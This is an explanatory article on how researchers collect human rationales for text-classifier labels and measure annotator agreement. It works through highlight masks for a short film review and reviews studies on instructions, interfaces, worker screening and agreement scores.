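# Collecting and reconciling human explanations of text-classifier decisions: majority votes and annotator agreement

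## What a human explanation of a text label is

Text classification means sorting texts into predefined categories. For example, a film review might be classified as positive or negative, and a social media post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The category a text receives is its label, and a classifier is a program that assigns labels. Most classifiers learn from texts that people, called annotators, have already labeled. Annotators may be researchers, students, specialists such as lawyers and doctors, or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

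A label records what an annotator decided but not why, so some researchers also ask for the reason. A rationale is a person's stated reason for a label. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of such explanations and describes them as answers to the question "why is [input] assigned [label]?"

### Marked words and written reasons

Annotators usually explain a label in one of two forms. A highlight rationale consists of words or longer spans that the annotator marks in the text. A free-text rationale is a comment in the annotator's own words. Terms for these forms vary. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call them extractive and abstractive in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, while fact-checking researchers tend to call highlights "evidence".

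Three annotators, A, B and C, label the six-word review "Clumsy dialogue, awful and far overlong" as negative, and each marks the words that justify the label. A marks "clumsy" and "awful". B marks the same two words and "dialogue". C marks "awful" and "overlong". A computer stores each annotator's highlight as a mask, a string of digits with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for each unmarked one.

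| Annotator | clumsy | dialogue | awful | and | far | overlong | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 101000 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 111000 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 001001 |

The three agree completely on the label, yet no two of their masks are the same. Only "awful" has everyone's mark.

A free-text rationale for the same review might read, "The reviewer attacks the script and the length and has nothing good to say." The masks can't capture the last part of that sentence, because annotators can't mark missing praise. This is a serious limit for some labels. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a dataset of online comments in which annotators look for personal attacks. The absence of offensive content justifies the label "no attack", so annotators have nothing to highlight.

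Free-text explanations can also draw on knowledge from outside the text being labeled. One dataset in their review contains pairs of sentences, and the annotator explains why the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence has a race dog running on a track and the second has it running around its yard. The label is "contradiction", and the annotator explains it with a fact that neither sentence contains, that a race track is not usually in someone's yard.

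Highlights also omit the reasoning that links the evidence to the label. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) gives a fact-checking example in which the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. An annotator can mark two sentences as evidence, one that introduces the album and one that reads "It was released on July 1, 1997". The highlights do not record that "It" refers to the album, which is the step that connects the two sentences. Tan concludes that such evidence does not, strictly speaking, explain anything, because it does not show how it leads to the label. The missing step is trivial in a six-word review, but it may be most of the reasoning in a long court judgment.

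Most calculations of votes and agreement still use highlights, because two annotators' highlights of the same text can be compared word by word, unlike their free-text comments.

### Enough evidence, or all of it

An annotator can explain a label by highlighting either enough of the text to justify it (a sufficient rationale) or everything in the text that supports it (an exhaustive rationale). Much of the literature calls the second property comprehensiveness.

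A rationale is sufficient if the label still follows when someone reads only the marked words. It is exhaustive if nothing in the unmarked words points to the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović apply the second check to a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer will not waste any more words on it. Marking "extraordinarily horrendous" is enough to justify "negative", but an exhaustive rationale must also include the refusal to write more, because that is also a sign of dislike.

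All three annotators' highlights of the six-word review pass the first check and fail the second. "Clumsy, awful" is plainly negative on its own, but A and B left "overlong" unmarked, and C left "clumsy" unmarked. An exhaustive highlight would include at least "clumsy", "awful" and "overlong", which is the mask 101001. These omissions are acceptable if the task was only to justify the label.

In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) require a rationale to be sufficient but treat exhaustiveness as optional. They collected new, exhaustive marks for several test sets because the existing marks were not necessarily complete. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that very few projects explicitly ask annotators for all the supporting words, and the wording of such requests affects what people mark.

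The difference matters when someone compares a model's explanation with a person's. Suppose a model picks out "clumsy", "awful" and "overlong" as the basis for a negative label. Scored against A's mask, "overlong" counts as a mistake, even though it is good evidence and A merely stopped before reaching it. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that human highlights that are only sufficient are not a fair standard for scoring model highlights that aim to be exhaustive.

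### Where the practice came from

The term "annotator rationale" goes back to *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), which aimed to reduce the number of labelled examples a classifier needs. A classifier needs many because a label alone doesn't show which of the hundreds of words in a document were responsible for it. Zaidan and colleagues reasoned that an annotator who has already read and labelled a document should be able to mark a few telling phrases with little extra effort, and that this should spare the learning algorithm much of the search for relevant words.

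The first rationales came from a set of 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the study's three authors read 1,800 of them and highlighted phrases that supported the known label, between eight and nine per review on average. The guidelines asked for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it, but also said "do not need to go out of your way to mark everything". The rationales were therefore designed to be sufficient but not exhaustive.

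The classifier was a support vector machine, which in this case gives every word a numerical weight and labels a review by the sign of the weighted sum. To use the highlights, Zaidan and colleagues made altered copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted. A copy lacks a piece of evidence that a person found significant, so the classifier ought to be less sure of its label. As a formula:

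y (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

Here x is the original review as a list of numbers showing which words it contains, v is the copy, w is the list of word weights, y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and μ is the margin by which confidence must drop. The training procedure may violate this condition for individual copies, at a penalty. If the six-word review were in the training set and an annotator had marked "awful", x and v would differ only in that word, so the condition would push its weight well below zero.

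With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on unseen reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. Highlighting only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%, nearly the whole benefit. Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on reviews with the highlighted phrases deleted, which lowered accuracy. Training on only the highlighted phrases lowered it more. The highlights covered much of the useful evidence, but the classifiers also learned a lot from words the annotator had not highlighted.

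The learning experiments used one person's highlights, so there was no need to combine highlights from several people. That need became pressing later, when researchers moved to crowd workers and to topics on which people disagree more than they do about films.

### What researchers use rationales for

Rationales are still used to train classifiers, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite one estimate that a document with rationales can be as useful as up to 20 without them. The training methods have changed as the models have. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to detect hate speech and adjust each network's attention, the internal weights it places on the words of a post, towards the words that people marked.

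Asking for rationales can also improve the labels themselves. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search topic. Some workers gave only a judgment, and others also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported it. Looking at the judgments alone, a single worker's accuracy was 65% without this requirement and 80% with it. Agreement among workers rose from 0.61 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kutlu and colleagues had expected an improvement because they thought that people who must justify an answer think harder, and that coming up with a credible excerpt for a random answer is about as much work as doing the task honestly. Workers with some practice needed 29 seconds per page instead of 27, whereas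 marking phrases in the film-review study roughly doubled the time for most annotators.

The third use of human rationales is as ground truth for model explanations. A researcher has a classifier label a text, obtains a list of the words that supposedly led to the label, and compares it with a reference rationale, the human rationale that serves as the correct answer. ERASER made this comparison a standard test. *HateXplain* (2020) extended it to hate speech with a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three annotators labelled each post and marked the words behind their labels in posts that most of them judged hateful or offensive. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, made the same comparison for four language models that quote the parts of a text behind their own answers. On English film reviews,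 the overlap with human marks, corrected for chance, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. In some recent work, language models replace the annotators. *LIME-LLM* (2026) tested a procedure for marking texts with a language model against *HateXplain*'s human highlights, then used it to mark about 6,000 film-review sentences that had no human rationales.

### A person's reasons and a classifier's reasons

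In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness when they score a model's explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers often measure it by how closely the words in the explanation match the words that annotators marked. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. A common test deletes the supposedly important words from the text and measures how far the model's confidence falls.

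Annotators A, B and C explained why the review deserves the label "negative". Interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their outputs, instead ask why a particular classifier produced "negative". That question is about the classifier's mechanism, which none of the three annotators has seen.

The answers can differ completely. Suppose the word "dialogue" appeared mainly in complaints in a classifier's training reviews. The classifier might then label the six-word review negative only because of "dialogue". A faithful explanation would be the mask 010000, which shares no words with A's highlight or C's. An explanation that listed "clumsy" and "awful" would match A's highlight exactly but would be false. If the classifier wrongly labeled the review positive, the human marks could not explain the error, because they are reasons for the negative label.

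The example is invented, but classifiers do pick up such patterns. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) found that classifiers of film reviews were sensitive to mentions of genre, which is no reason to call a review good or bad. Brandl and Eberle ran methods that calculate each word's influence from a model's internal computations. On news articles about forced labour, these methods often gave the highest scores to the marker that opens the input, and they also favoured names of news agencies, dates and fragments of web addresses. The model needs the opening marker to process the text, but no annotator would give it as a reason.

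Confusing the two kinds of reason can do harm outside the laboratory. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect how the program works, the judge may trust a prediction that should not be trusted. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise warns that a readable and persuasive explanation of what a present-day language model did can still be wrong.

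Annotators normally supply the first kind of reason, and it is disputed whether this can stand in for the second. The "human rationale" in a benchmark is seldom what any one person marked, so using human highlights as ground truth depends on a series of earlier choices. With several annotators per text, the work usually proceeds as follows.

1. Researchers collect labels and rationales from several annotators for each text.
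2. They measure how far the annotators agree, on the labels and on the marked words.
3. They filter the texts and drop those on which the labels do not reach a required level of agreement.
4. They merge the highlights of each remaining text into one, for instance by a majority vote on every word.
5. They use the merged highlight as the reference against which they score a model's explanation.

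## How explanations are collected from annotators

Before annotation begins, researchers must decide which label the annotators will explain, how to word the request, how annotators will mark the text on screen and who may take part. Published datasets often omit some of these details. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, checked the seven datasets in the ERASER benchmark. They found that three reported the annotators' qualifications and the other four provided detailed instructions, but none included both. Controlled experiments suggest that some of these details change the highlights a great deal and others very little.

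### Whose label the annotator explains

In the simplest arrangement, annotators choose a label and then justify their choice. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators read pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They also answer the question "Why did you pick this label?" and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. In one pair, a little girl is running on the beach, and the second sentence gives her age as two. If one annotator answers "implies" and another "neither", the researchers can read both explanations to see what the disagreement is about.

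Many projects fix the label in advance. Chiang and Lee gave workers a text with its correct answer and asked only for the words that supported it. The first film-review rationales likewise supported a label that the annotator already knew. Fixing the label makes highlights easier to compare, because they all justify the same answer, but it also hides disagreement. An annotator who would have chosen another label has to argue for one they reject, and the data doesn't record this. Herrewijnen and colleagues distinguish explanations that a decision-maker gives while deciding from those that an outsider, who sees only the result, constructs afterwards.

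A majority vote can also determine the label that annotators explain. Suppose two annotators call a post offensive and a third calls it normal. If the researchers ask all three which words make the post offensive, the third has to justify a label they disagree with. If the researchers ask only the two who agree, they don't learn why the third found the post harmless. In *HateXplain*, the vote determined which posts received highlights, so posts that most annotators considered normal have none.

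Sometimes a program assigns the label. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) draws on the routine work of cancer registries, where software codes pathology reports for features such as the site of the tumour. Specialists in oncology data check about a tenth of the coded reports and highlight supporting passages. This produced 99,125 usable rationales from 89,718 reports, far more than most research projects could pay for. The specialists see the code the software assigned before they highlight anything, which may influence where they look.

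Annotators can also check reasons that a model has already marked. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), a language model produced the highlights and two people verified a sample of them. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.84 on 195 sentences from film reviews and 0.64 on 51 sentences from a test of grammar. These are high values for highlights, but both people started from the same suggestions, which may explain some of the agreement. There is reason to suspect this because *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales written by language models changed people's opinions of how plausible an answer was. Kutlu and colleagues similarly worry that even good suggested highlights could lead annotators to settle for weaker reasons than they would have found alone.

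### Ten film reviews and 332 annotators

Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, ran the first study devoted to how explanations are collected. They recruited 332 people through the crowd-work site Prolific and gave everyone the same ten film reviews, 2,254 words in all. Two reviews were very positive, two very negative, two long and two short, and the last two mostly summarized the film. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative, then marked the words that supported their label on the next screen. Each participant saw only one version of the task, and the analysis compares groups of 18.

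The first phase compared six sets of instructions.

- A neutral version asked for the most important words and phrases that suggested the label.
- A second version used the wording of the original film-review study, which asks what would tell someone to see the film or not to see it.
- A third asked for "ALL" the words and phrases that suggested the label.
- A fourth asked only for words that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews.
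- The last two told participants to aim for 10% to 20% of the words, and one of them displayed a running count.

The wording of the instructions made little difference. The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the group, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Even asking for "ALL" the words did not reliably produce longer rationales. Individual habits mattered much more. Among participants who received the original study's wording, a quarter marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter more than 18.2%.

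In the second phase, some participants also had to mark evidence for the label they had not chosen. For example, someone who had called a review positive looked for words that might suggest it was negative. The median participant in these groups marked 3.5% to 4.8% of the words as evidence for the opposite label and 10.3% to 12.9% as evidence for the chosen one. When annotators highlight evidence only for their chosen label, the opposing evidence is left unmarked, just like neutral text.

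Under two of the three wordings in this phase, 72% and 78% of participants marked at least one word as evidence for both labels. The word "interesting" is praise by itself, but a review that calls a story "not very interesting" is negative. A list of isolated words can't show that "interesting" counts against the film only because of the "not" before it.

The third phase changed the screen. Until then, participants could either click on single words or drag the cursor across several at once. Sullivan and colleagues now removed dragging for some groups, and asked one of these for "words" instead of "words and phrases". The results for the three groups were:

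| How participants marked | What they were to mark | Median share of words marked | Marked all of "worst movie I have seen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking or dragging | Words and phrases | 14.2% | 9 of 18 |
| Clicking only | Words and phrases | 5.7% | 3 of 18 |
| Clicking only | Words | 4.5% | 1 of 18 |

All 54 people in these groups marked "worst", but they differed in how much of the surrounding phrase they included. The same thing could happen with the six-word review "Clumsy dialogue, awful and far overlong". An annotator who drags from "awful" to "overlong" produces the mask 001111, and one who clicks on just those two words produces 001001. Both may have had the same evidence in mind, but the first marked twice as many words.

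Clicking also changed the kinds of words people chose. Adjectives made up 17.1% of the marked words in the group that could drag and 37.4% in the group that clicked on "words". Clicking can also lose the meaning of a passage. One reviewer wrote that the film would be worth watching only if every other film on earth had been destroyed. Most people who could not drag marked only the last word, "destroyed", which says little about the film on its own.

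Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that instructions strongly affect the form and completeness of rationales. Its results support such an effect for the interface and for the choice between "words" and "words and phrases", but not for the six wordings in the first phase.

Participants almost always agreed on the labels. Alpha for labels was 1.0 in every group on six of the ten reviews, and at least 0.8 on the others. For highlights, it averaged between 0.28 and 0.35 in the groups of the first two phases that explained only their chosen label. It was lower, 0.19 to 0.26, for evidence supporting the opposite label. Agreement was generally highest on short reviews and lowest on long or ambiguous ones.

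The group that clicked on "words" reached 0.38, the best average in the study. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that researchers who want consistent highlights might do without dragging. However, the group that clicked on "words and phrases" reached only 0.29, no better than many groups that could drag. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking for single words.

The study also shows how much a small panel's results depend on who is in it. For each version of the task, Sullivan and colleagues counted how many people marked each word, then compared these counts between versions. With all 18 people, the counts under the six instructions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). With three people drawn at random from each group, the average correlations fell to between 0.56 and 0.65. Nearly everyone marks the same few words, but people differ on many others,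 so three annotators give only a rough idea of how a larger group would mark the text. Many rationale datasets, including *HateXplain*, have three annotators per text.

Individual marking habits affect datasets even more when each text has only one annotator. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) points out that the result then depends on whether that person is a "lumper", someone inclined to mark long stretches. In the third phase of Sullivan and colleagues' study, individual participants who were free to choose phrases marked between 1.3% and 27.8% of the words.

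Some projects try to control this by defining the unit that annotators mark. The guidelines for *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset about moral language in hate speech, define each marked span as the smallest piece of text that conveys the moral sentiment. On its Portuguese texts, the average overlap between annotators' marks was between 0.55 and 0.63, where 1 means identical marks. That is fairly high, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much the definition contributed.

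### Changing the workers and the instructions

Chiang and Lee varied both the annotators and the instructions, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They took 100 items each from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and CoS-E, a dataset of multiple-choice questions that test common sense. They picked by hand only items whose labels were correct and easy to infer from the text. These conditions were favourable, since real datasets contain harder and more ambiguous texts. Three workers annotated each item, and each had to mark at least one word.

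In the first experiment, all workers received the same instructions but had different approval rates (the share of their past jobs that employers had accepted). Workers with approval rates above 80% left about 17% of the annotations for the common-sense questions empty, although the instructions warned that empty answers would lead to rejection. For workers with rates above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%.

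Approval rates were a weaker guide to the quality of the other annotations. At every approval level, Chiang and Lee found workers who marked only the first word of a text, missed obvious evidence or marked mainly punctuation and words such as "the". Even some workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification, given for a strong record across many jobs, produced consistently poor work. The time workers spent was also hard to interpret. On the common-sense questions, workers with approval rates above 95% took 52 seconds, while those above 80% took 22. On the film reviews, the less qualified group took longer, 71 seconds against 30, partly because about a third of them spent more than 90 seconds on each sentence.

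For the second experiment, Chiang and Lee selected workers by hand. They ran ten trial tasks for people with approval rates above 95% and more than 5,000 accepted jobs, then kept those who took a reasonable time and repeatedly gave valid answers. They tried not to favour any style of marking. These workers received one of seven instructions.

Four of the instructions were vague, asking for either "words" or "parts" of the text that either "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Workers treated all four as much the same request, and asking for "parts" did not produce longer highlights. When asked for "words that support" the answer, they marked on average 36% of a film-review sentence and 32% of a common-sense question. These shares are much larger than in Sullivan and colleagues' study, probably because a few telling words take up more of a single sentence than of a whole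 review.

Two other instructions each came with four worked examples, which marked only the key words in one set and complete phrases in the other. Workers followed the examples, and those who saw marked phrases produced clearly longer highlights. The last instruction asked workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the answer. This led to the shortest highlights on both datasets, with the fewest function words.

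The removal test also produced the highest agreement on the film reviews, measured by Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected score. Agreement was much lower under the other instructions, and worked examples did not raise it. Workers who saw examples of marked phrases marked longer passages but still disagreed about which ones to mark. Highlights collected under different instructions mostly matched poorly. Those from the removal test matched the rest somewhat better, perhaps because they tended to be the core of what other workers marked.

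Most of these patterns did not hold for the common-sense questions, where agreement was higher. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the questions were shorter and people share common sense more than tastes in film. An instruction that works well on one dataset may therefore do little on another. When Chiang and Lee used the highlights as the reference for scoring methods that explain models, the choice of instruction also changed some methods' scores.

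In both experiments, rewording a general request for important words had little effect. Annotators changed what they marked when researchers gave them something more concrete, such as a different way of selecting text, an example to imitate or a test to apply to each word.

### Effects on labels and working time

The best evidence that asking annotators for a reason improves their labels comes from Kutlu and colleagues' study of web pages and search topics, which extends a 2016 paper by McDonnell and others from the same group. Workers who had to support their judgments with an excerpt were more accurate, even though the researchers did not use the excerpts in that comparison.

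The benefit remained when several workers judged each page. Kutlu and colleagues measured accuracy against existing judgments from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST.

| Procedure | Judgments per page | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment only | 1 | 65% |
| Judgment with excerpt | 1 | 80% |
| Judgment with excerpt, then one reviewer | 2 | 85% |
| Judgment only, majority vote | 5 | 84% |
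| Judgment with excerpt, majority vote | 5 | 92% |
| Judgment with excerpt, outliers removed, majority vote | 5 | 96% |
| Judgment with excerpt, then four reviewers, majority vote | 5 | 96% |

Three judgments per page with excerpts were enough for almost 90% accuracy, which was higher than the accuracy of five judgments without excerpts. Differences in workers' experience don't seem to explain the gain. Among workers who completed at least 20 pages, accuracy was 63% without excerpts and 78.5% with them. Among the others, it was 61.5% without excerpts and 74.7% with them.

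In the review stage, a second worker saw the page, the first worker's judgment and the excerpt, and either confirmed the judgment or changed it. A reviewer who sees only a judgment has to redo the work to check it, but an excerpt can expose a mistake at once. One worker marked a page as "definitely not relevant" to someone looking for a dog to adopt, but quoted a passage about rescue dogs that needed homes, and the reviewer corrected the judgment. The review stage fixed 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones.

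Kutlu and colleagues compared the excerpts that different workers gave for the same page and discarded judgments whose excerpts shared little text with anyone else's, reasoning that accurate workers tend to find similar passages. The filtering worked in this study, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers found that it lowered accuracy.

Other researchers have had less success with written justifications. According to Kutlu and colleagues, Chang and others (2017) found that asking for free-text justifications did not by itself make image labels more accurate. Drapeau and others (2016) got better labels by having workers justify their answers and then reconsider them in light of an opposing argument, but spending the same budget on additional labels gave higher accuracy. Kutlu and colleagues think excerpts work better partly because they are easier to check. A program can verify that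 a quoted passage appears on the page, whereas free-text boxes collect unhelpful comments that are hard to filter out.

The researchers paid five cents per page with or without an excerpt, so people who expected the excerpt to take longer may have avoided that version or rushed it. The groups could therefore have differed in unmeasured ways, which would weaken the result.

Excerpts also work badly for irrelevant pages, because workers can't quote what is missing. They quoted whatever the page was mainly about, such as an advertisement for Adobe Flash Player on a page that should have concerned a radio programme. One pasted the Latin filler text from an unfinished website, and others wrote "N/A". Kutlu and colleagues considered dropping the requirement for irrelevant pages but kept it, because workers might then have chosen "not relevant" to save effort. Hasanain and others (2020) instead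 let annotators choose from a list of standard reasons for such pages, with a text box for anything else.

Estimates of how much extra time explanations take vary widely. Experienced workers in Kutlu and colleagues' study took hardly any longer when they also had to provide an excerpt, but Sullivan and colleagues found that labelling and highlighting took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone, and marking evidence for both labels took about 3.8 times as long. At the 2.5-fold rate, annotators could label and highlight only 400 reviews in the time they need to label 1,000, so collecting highlights makes sense only if the 400 highlighted reviews are at least as useful as 1,000 labelled ones.

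The tasks explain much of the difference. Sullivan and colleagues' participants searched whole reviews for every phrase worth marking, and they did only ten reviews. Kutlu and colleagues' workers could stop at the first suitable passage, and the small difference applies to workers who had done at least 20 pages. These workers were also slower with excerpts at first but caught up with practice. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention that the extra step can be avoided by tracking annotators' eyes as they read and recording which words they look at. However, people also look at words that play no part in their decision.

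### Screening workers

Most projects that use crowd workers restrict who can take part, drop some participants afterwards, or do both. *Arguments that Alter Minds*, for example, accepted only people in the United States whose main language was English, who had at least an undergraduate degree and whose approval rate was 99% or higher. Such rules may keep out careless workers, but they also limit whose reasons enter the dataset, so highlights presented as "human" reasoning may reflect only how graduates in the United States reason.

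Kutlu and colleagues chose not to screen annotators, arguing that approval rates have known flaws and that excluding whole regions covers up poor task design. They still obtained good labels. But Chiang and Lee found that results without restrictions "can be catastrophic". Their task was easier to fake, because annotators already had the correct label and only needed to mark a word, so they could click on the first one. Kutlu and colleagues' annotators had to find a believable passage on a web page, which meant reading at least part of it.

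Some projects hire specialists instead. Muscato and colleagues report agreement (alpha) for two hate-speech datasets. In HateXplain, which has three annotators per post, alpha is 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights. In HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, two experts reached 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights. Expertise may have helped, but the experts also had an easier choice, between two labels instead of three, and the texts differed in language and source.

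Researchers who screen workers after collection often look for odd patterns in their answers. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shoppers' intentions, excluded workers who overwhelmingly favoured one answer. The five workers it gives as examples chose their favourite option between 65% and 72% of the time. This may well show a lack of attention, but a careful worker could answer the same way if one option were usually right.

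Another common test is whether an annotator agrees with the others. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026) had five people rate each batch of arguments and kept the three who agreed most with the others. Agreement was low even among those three. For a subjective question, this may remove careless answers, but it is also designed to remove people with unusual opinions.

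In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well such methods separate the two groups. They needed datasets that still included answers from known spammers, people the original researchers had caught answering without doing the task properly. Only two of 22 candidates were suitable. In one, 123 people, 19 of them known spammers, rated the safety of 350 conversations. The other was a survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of them known spammers, about their working experience.

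Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by three measures of reliability and removed the lowest-ranked. The first was average kappa with the other annotators. The second, CrowdTruth, is also based on agreement but adjusts for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the true answer instead of spamming.

All three methods worked best when they removed very few people. On the safety ratings, kappa and MACE identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody did, as long as they removed less than about 10% of annotators. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. When more than about 5% of annotators were removed, the average answers generally moved away from those of the genuine annotators, and the range of opinions usually narrowed. The project that kept three annotators out of five removed 40%. It was meant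 to produce a consensus, whereas Fleisig and colleagues wanted to preserve the spread of opinion, but removing that many annotators is still likely to exclude many minority views.

The methods failed because they rely on spammers answering at random. Most real spammers in the two datasets had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. For example, if the majority considers eight of ten posts harmless and two offensive, a spammer who always clicks "harmless" matches the majority on eight. A careful reader who finds those two posts and three others offensive matches it on only seven. A screen based on simple agreement would remove the careful reader before the spammer.

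Correcting for chance would reverse the order in this small example, because always choosing the most common answer would no longer raise an annotator's score. The correction was less reliable on larger data. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer, screening by kappa still did no better than removing no annotators.

Neither dataset contains rationales, and the spammer labels rely on earlier researchers' judgment. But the problem is probably worse for highlights, because even careful annotators differ so much in what they mark. Sullivan and colleagues warn that pursuing consistent rationales "may exclude diverse opinions". Fleisig and colleagues recommend evidence that does not depend on agreement, such as the time spent on each item and test questions with one clear answer.

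Another option is to keep the annotators and try to improve their work. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech dataset in three languages, three people marked the words in each post that justified its label. Their initial agreement was between 61% and 80%. The researchers considered this too low, so they held more guidance sessions and had the annotators mark the posts again. Agreement rose, which could mean that the sessions cleared up misunderstandings or that they taught the annotators to mark what the organizers would have marked.

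Written explanations can also help separate mistakes from sincere disagreement. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses VariErrNLI, a dataset in which four annotators labelled about 500 sentence pairs. They could give a pair more than one label, with a one-sentence explanation for each, and produced 1,933 labels with explanations. In a second round, every annotator judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. A label that only one annotator chose can pass this test if the others accept its explanation, and annotators can reject their own earlier answers.

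## Measuring agreement between explanations

After several people have highlighted the same texts, researchers calculate how closely the highlights match. A high score suggests that the instructions were clear and that another group of annotators would mark similar words. If people's highlights match each other poorly, Herrewijnen and colleagues expect a model's explanations to match them poorly too. In their survey, they found at least seven ways of measuring agreement on rationales and no standard procedure.

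### Five scores for the same review

In the six-word review "Clumsy dialogue, awful and far overlong", annotator A's mask is 101000, B's is 111000 and C's is 001001.

Raw agreement is the share of words that two annotators either both marked or both left unmarked. A and B differ only on "dialogue", so they agree on five words out of six, or 0.83.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words both annotators marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked. Words that neither marked do not affect the score. A and B both marked "clumsy" and "awful", and only B marked "dialogue", so their IoU is 2/3, or 0.67.

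Pairwise F1 also ignores the words that neither marked:

F1 = 2 × (words both marked) / (words A marked + words B marked)

For A and B, F1 is 4/5, or 0.80. The measure comes from classifier scoring, where it combines precision (the share of the chosen words that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct words that were found). Between two annotators, F1 is the same whichever one's marks count as correct. For a single pair of highlights, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures rank pairs the same way, but F1 gives higher numbers.

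Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both annotators kept their marking rates but chose words at random. A marked a third of the words and B marked half. By chance, both would mark a word with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. So p_e = 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, and kappa is (0.83 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.67.

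| Pair | Raw agreement | IoU | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| A and C | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |

B and C have a kappa of 0 even though they both marked "awful". One of them marked three of the six words and the other marked two. If they had chosen those words at random, they would have shared one word on average, which is as many as they share here.

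Krippendorff's alpha covers all three annotators at once by comparing observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive text from documents, gives the version for words that are either marked or not:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Each of the six words has three pairs of annotators, 18 pairs in all. "Clumsy", "dialogue" and "overlong" each have two conflicting pairs, so the observed disagreement D_o is 6/18, or 0.33. The expected disagreement is the probability that two decisions drawn at random from all 18 (7 marks and 11 blanks) differ, which is 2 × 7 × 11 / (18 × 17) = 0.50. Alpha is therefore about 0.34, slightly above the average of the three kappas, 0.31.

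Alpha also works when the number of annotators varies from text to text, as in *HateXplain*, where two or three people highlighted each post. For two annotators with complete data, alpha and kappa are close but not equivalent, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, treats them as equivalent. A and B, for example, have an alpha of 0.69 and a kappa of 0.67. The gap is negligible when there are thousands of words and the annotators mark them at similar rates.

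### Unmarked words and unequal lengths

Raw agreement is misleading for highlights because people leave most words unmarked. Suppose two annotators both mark "awful" in a 100-word review and disagree on two other words. They agree on 98 of the 100 words, so their raw agreement is 0.98, although "awful" is the only word they both marked. In *HateXplain*, annotators marked about 5.5 words per post, and the average post has 23.4 words. Two people who marked that many words at random would still agree on about 64% of the words.

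Correcting for chance removes this advantage, but it makes the score depend on the length of the text. IoU and F1 stay the same in the 100-word review, while kappa rises for every pair:

| Pair | F1 at either length | Kappa, 6 words | Kappa, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| B and C | 0.40 | 0 | 0.39 |

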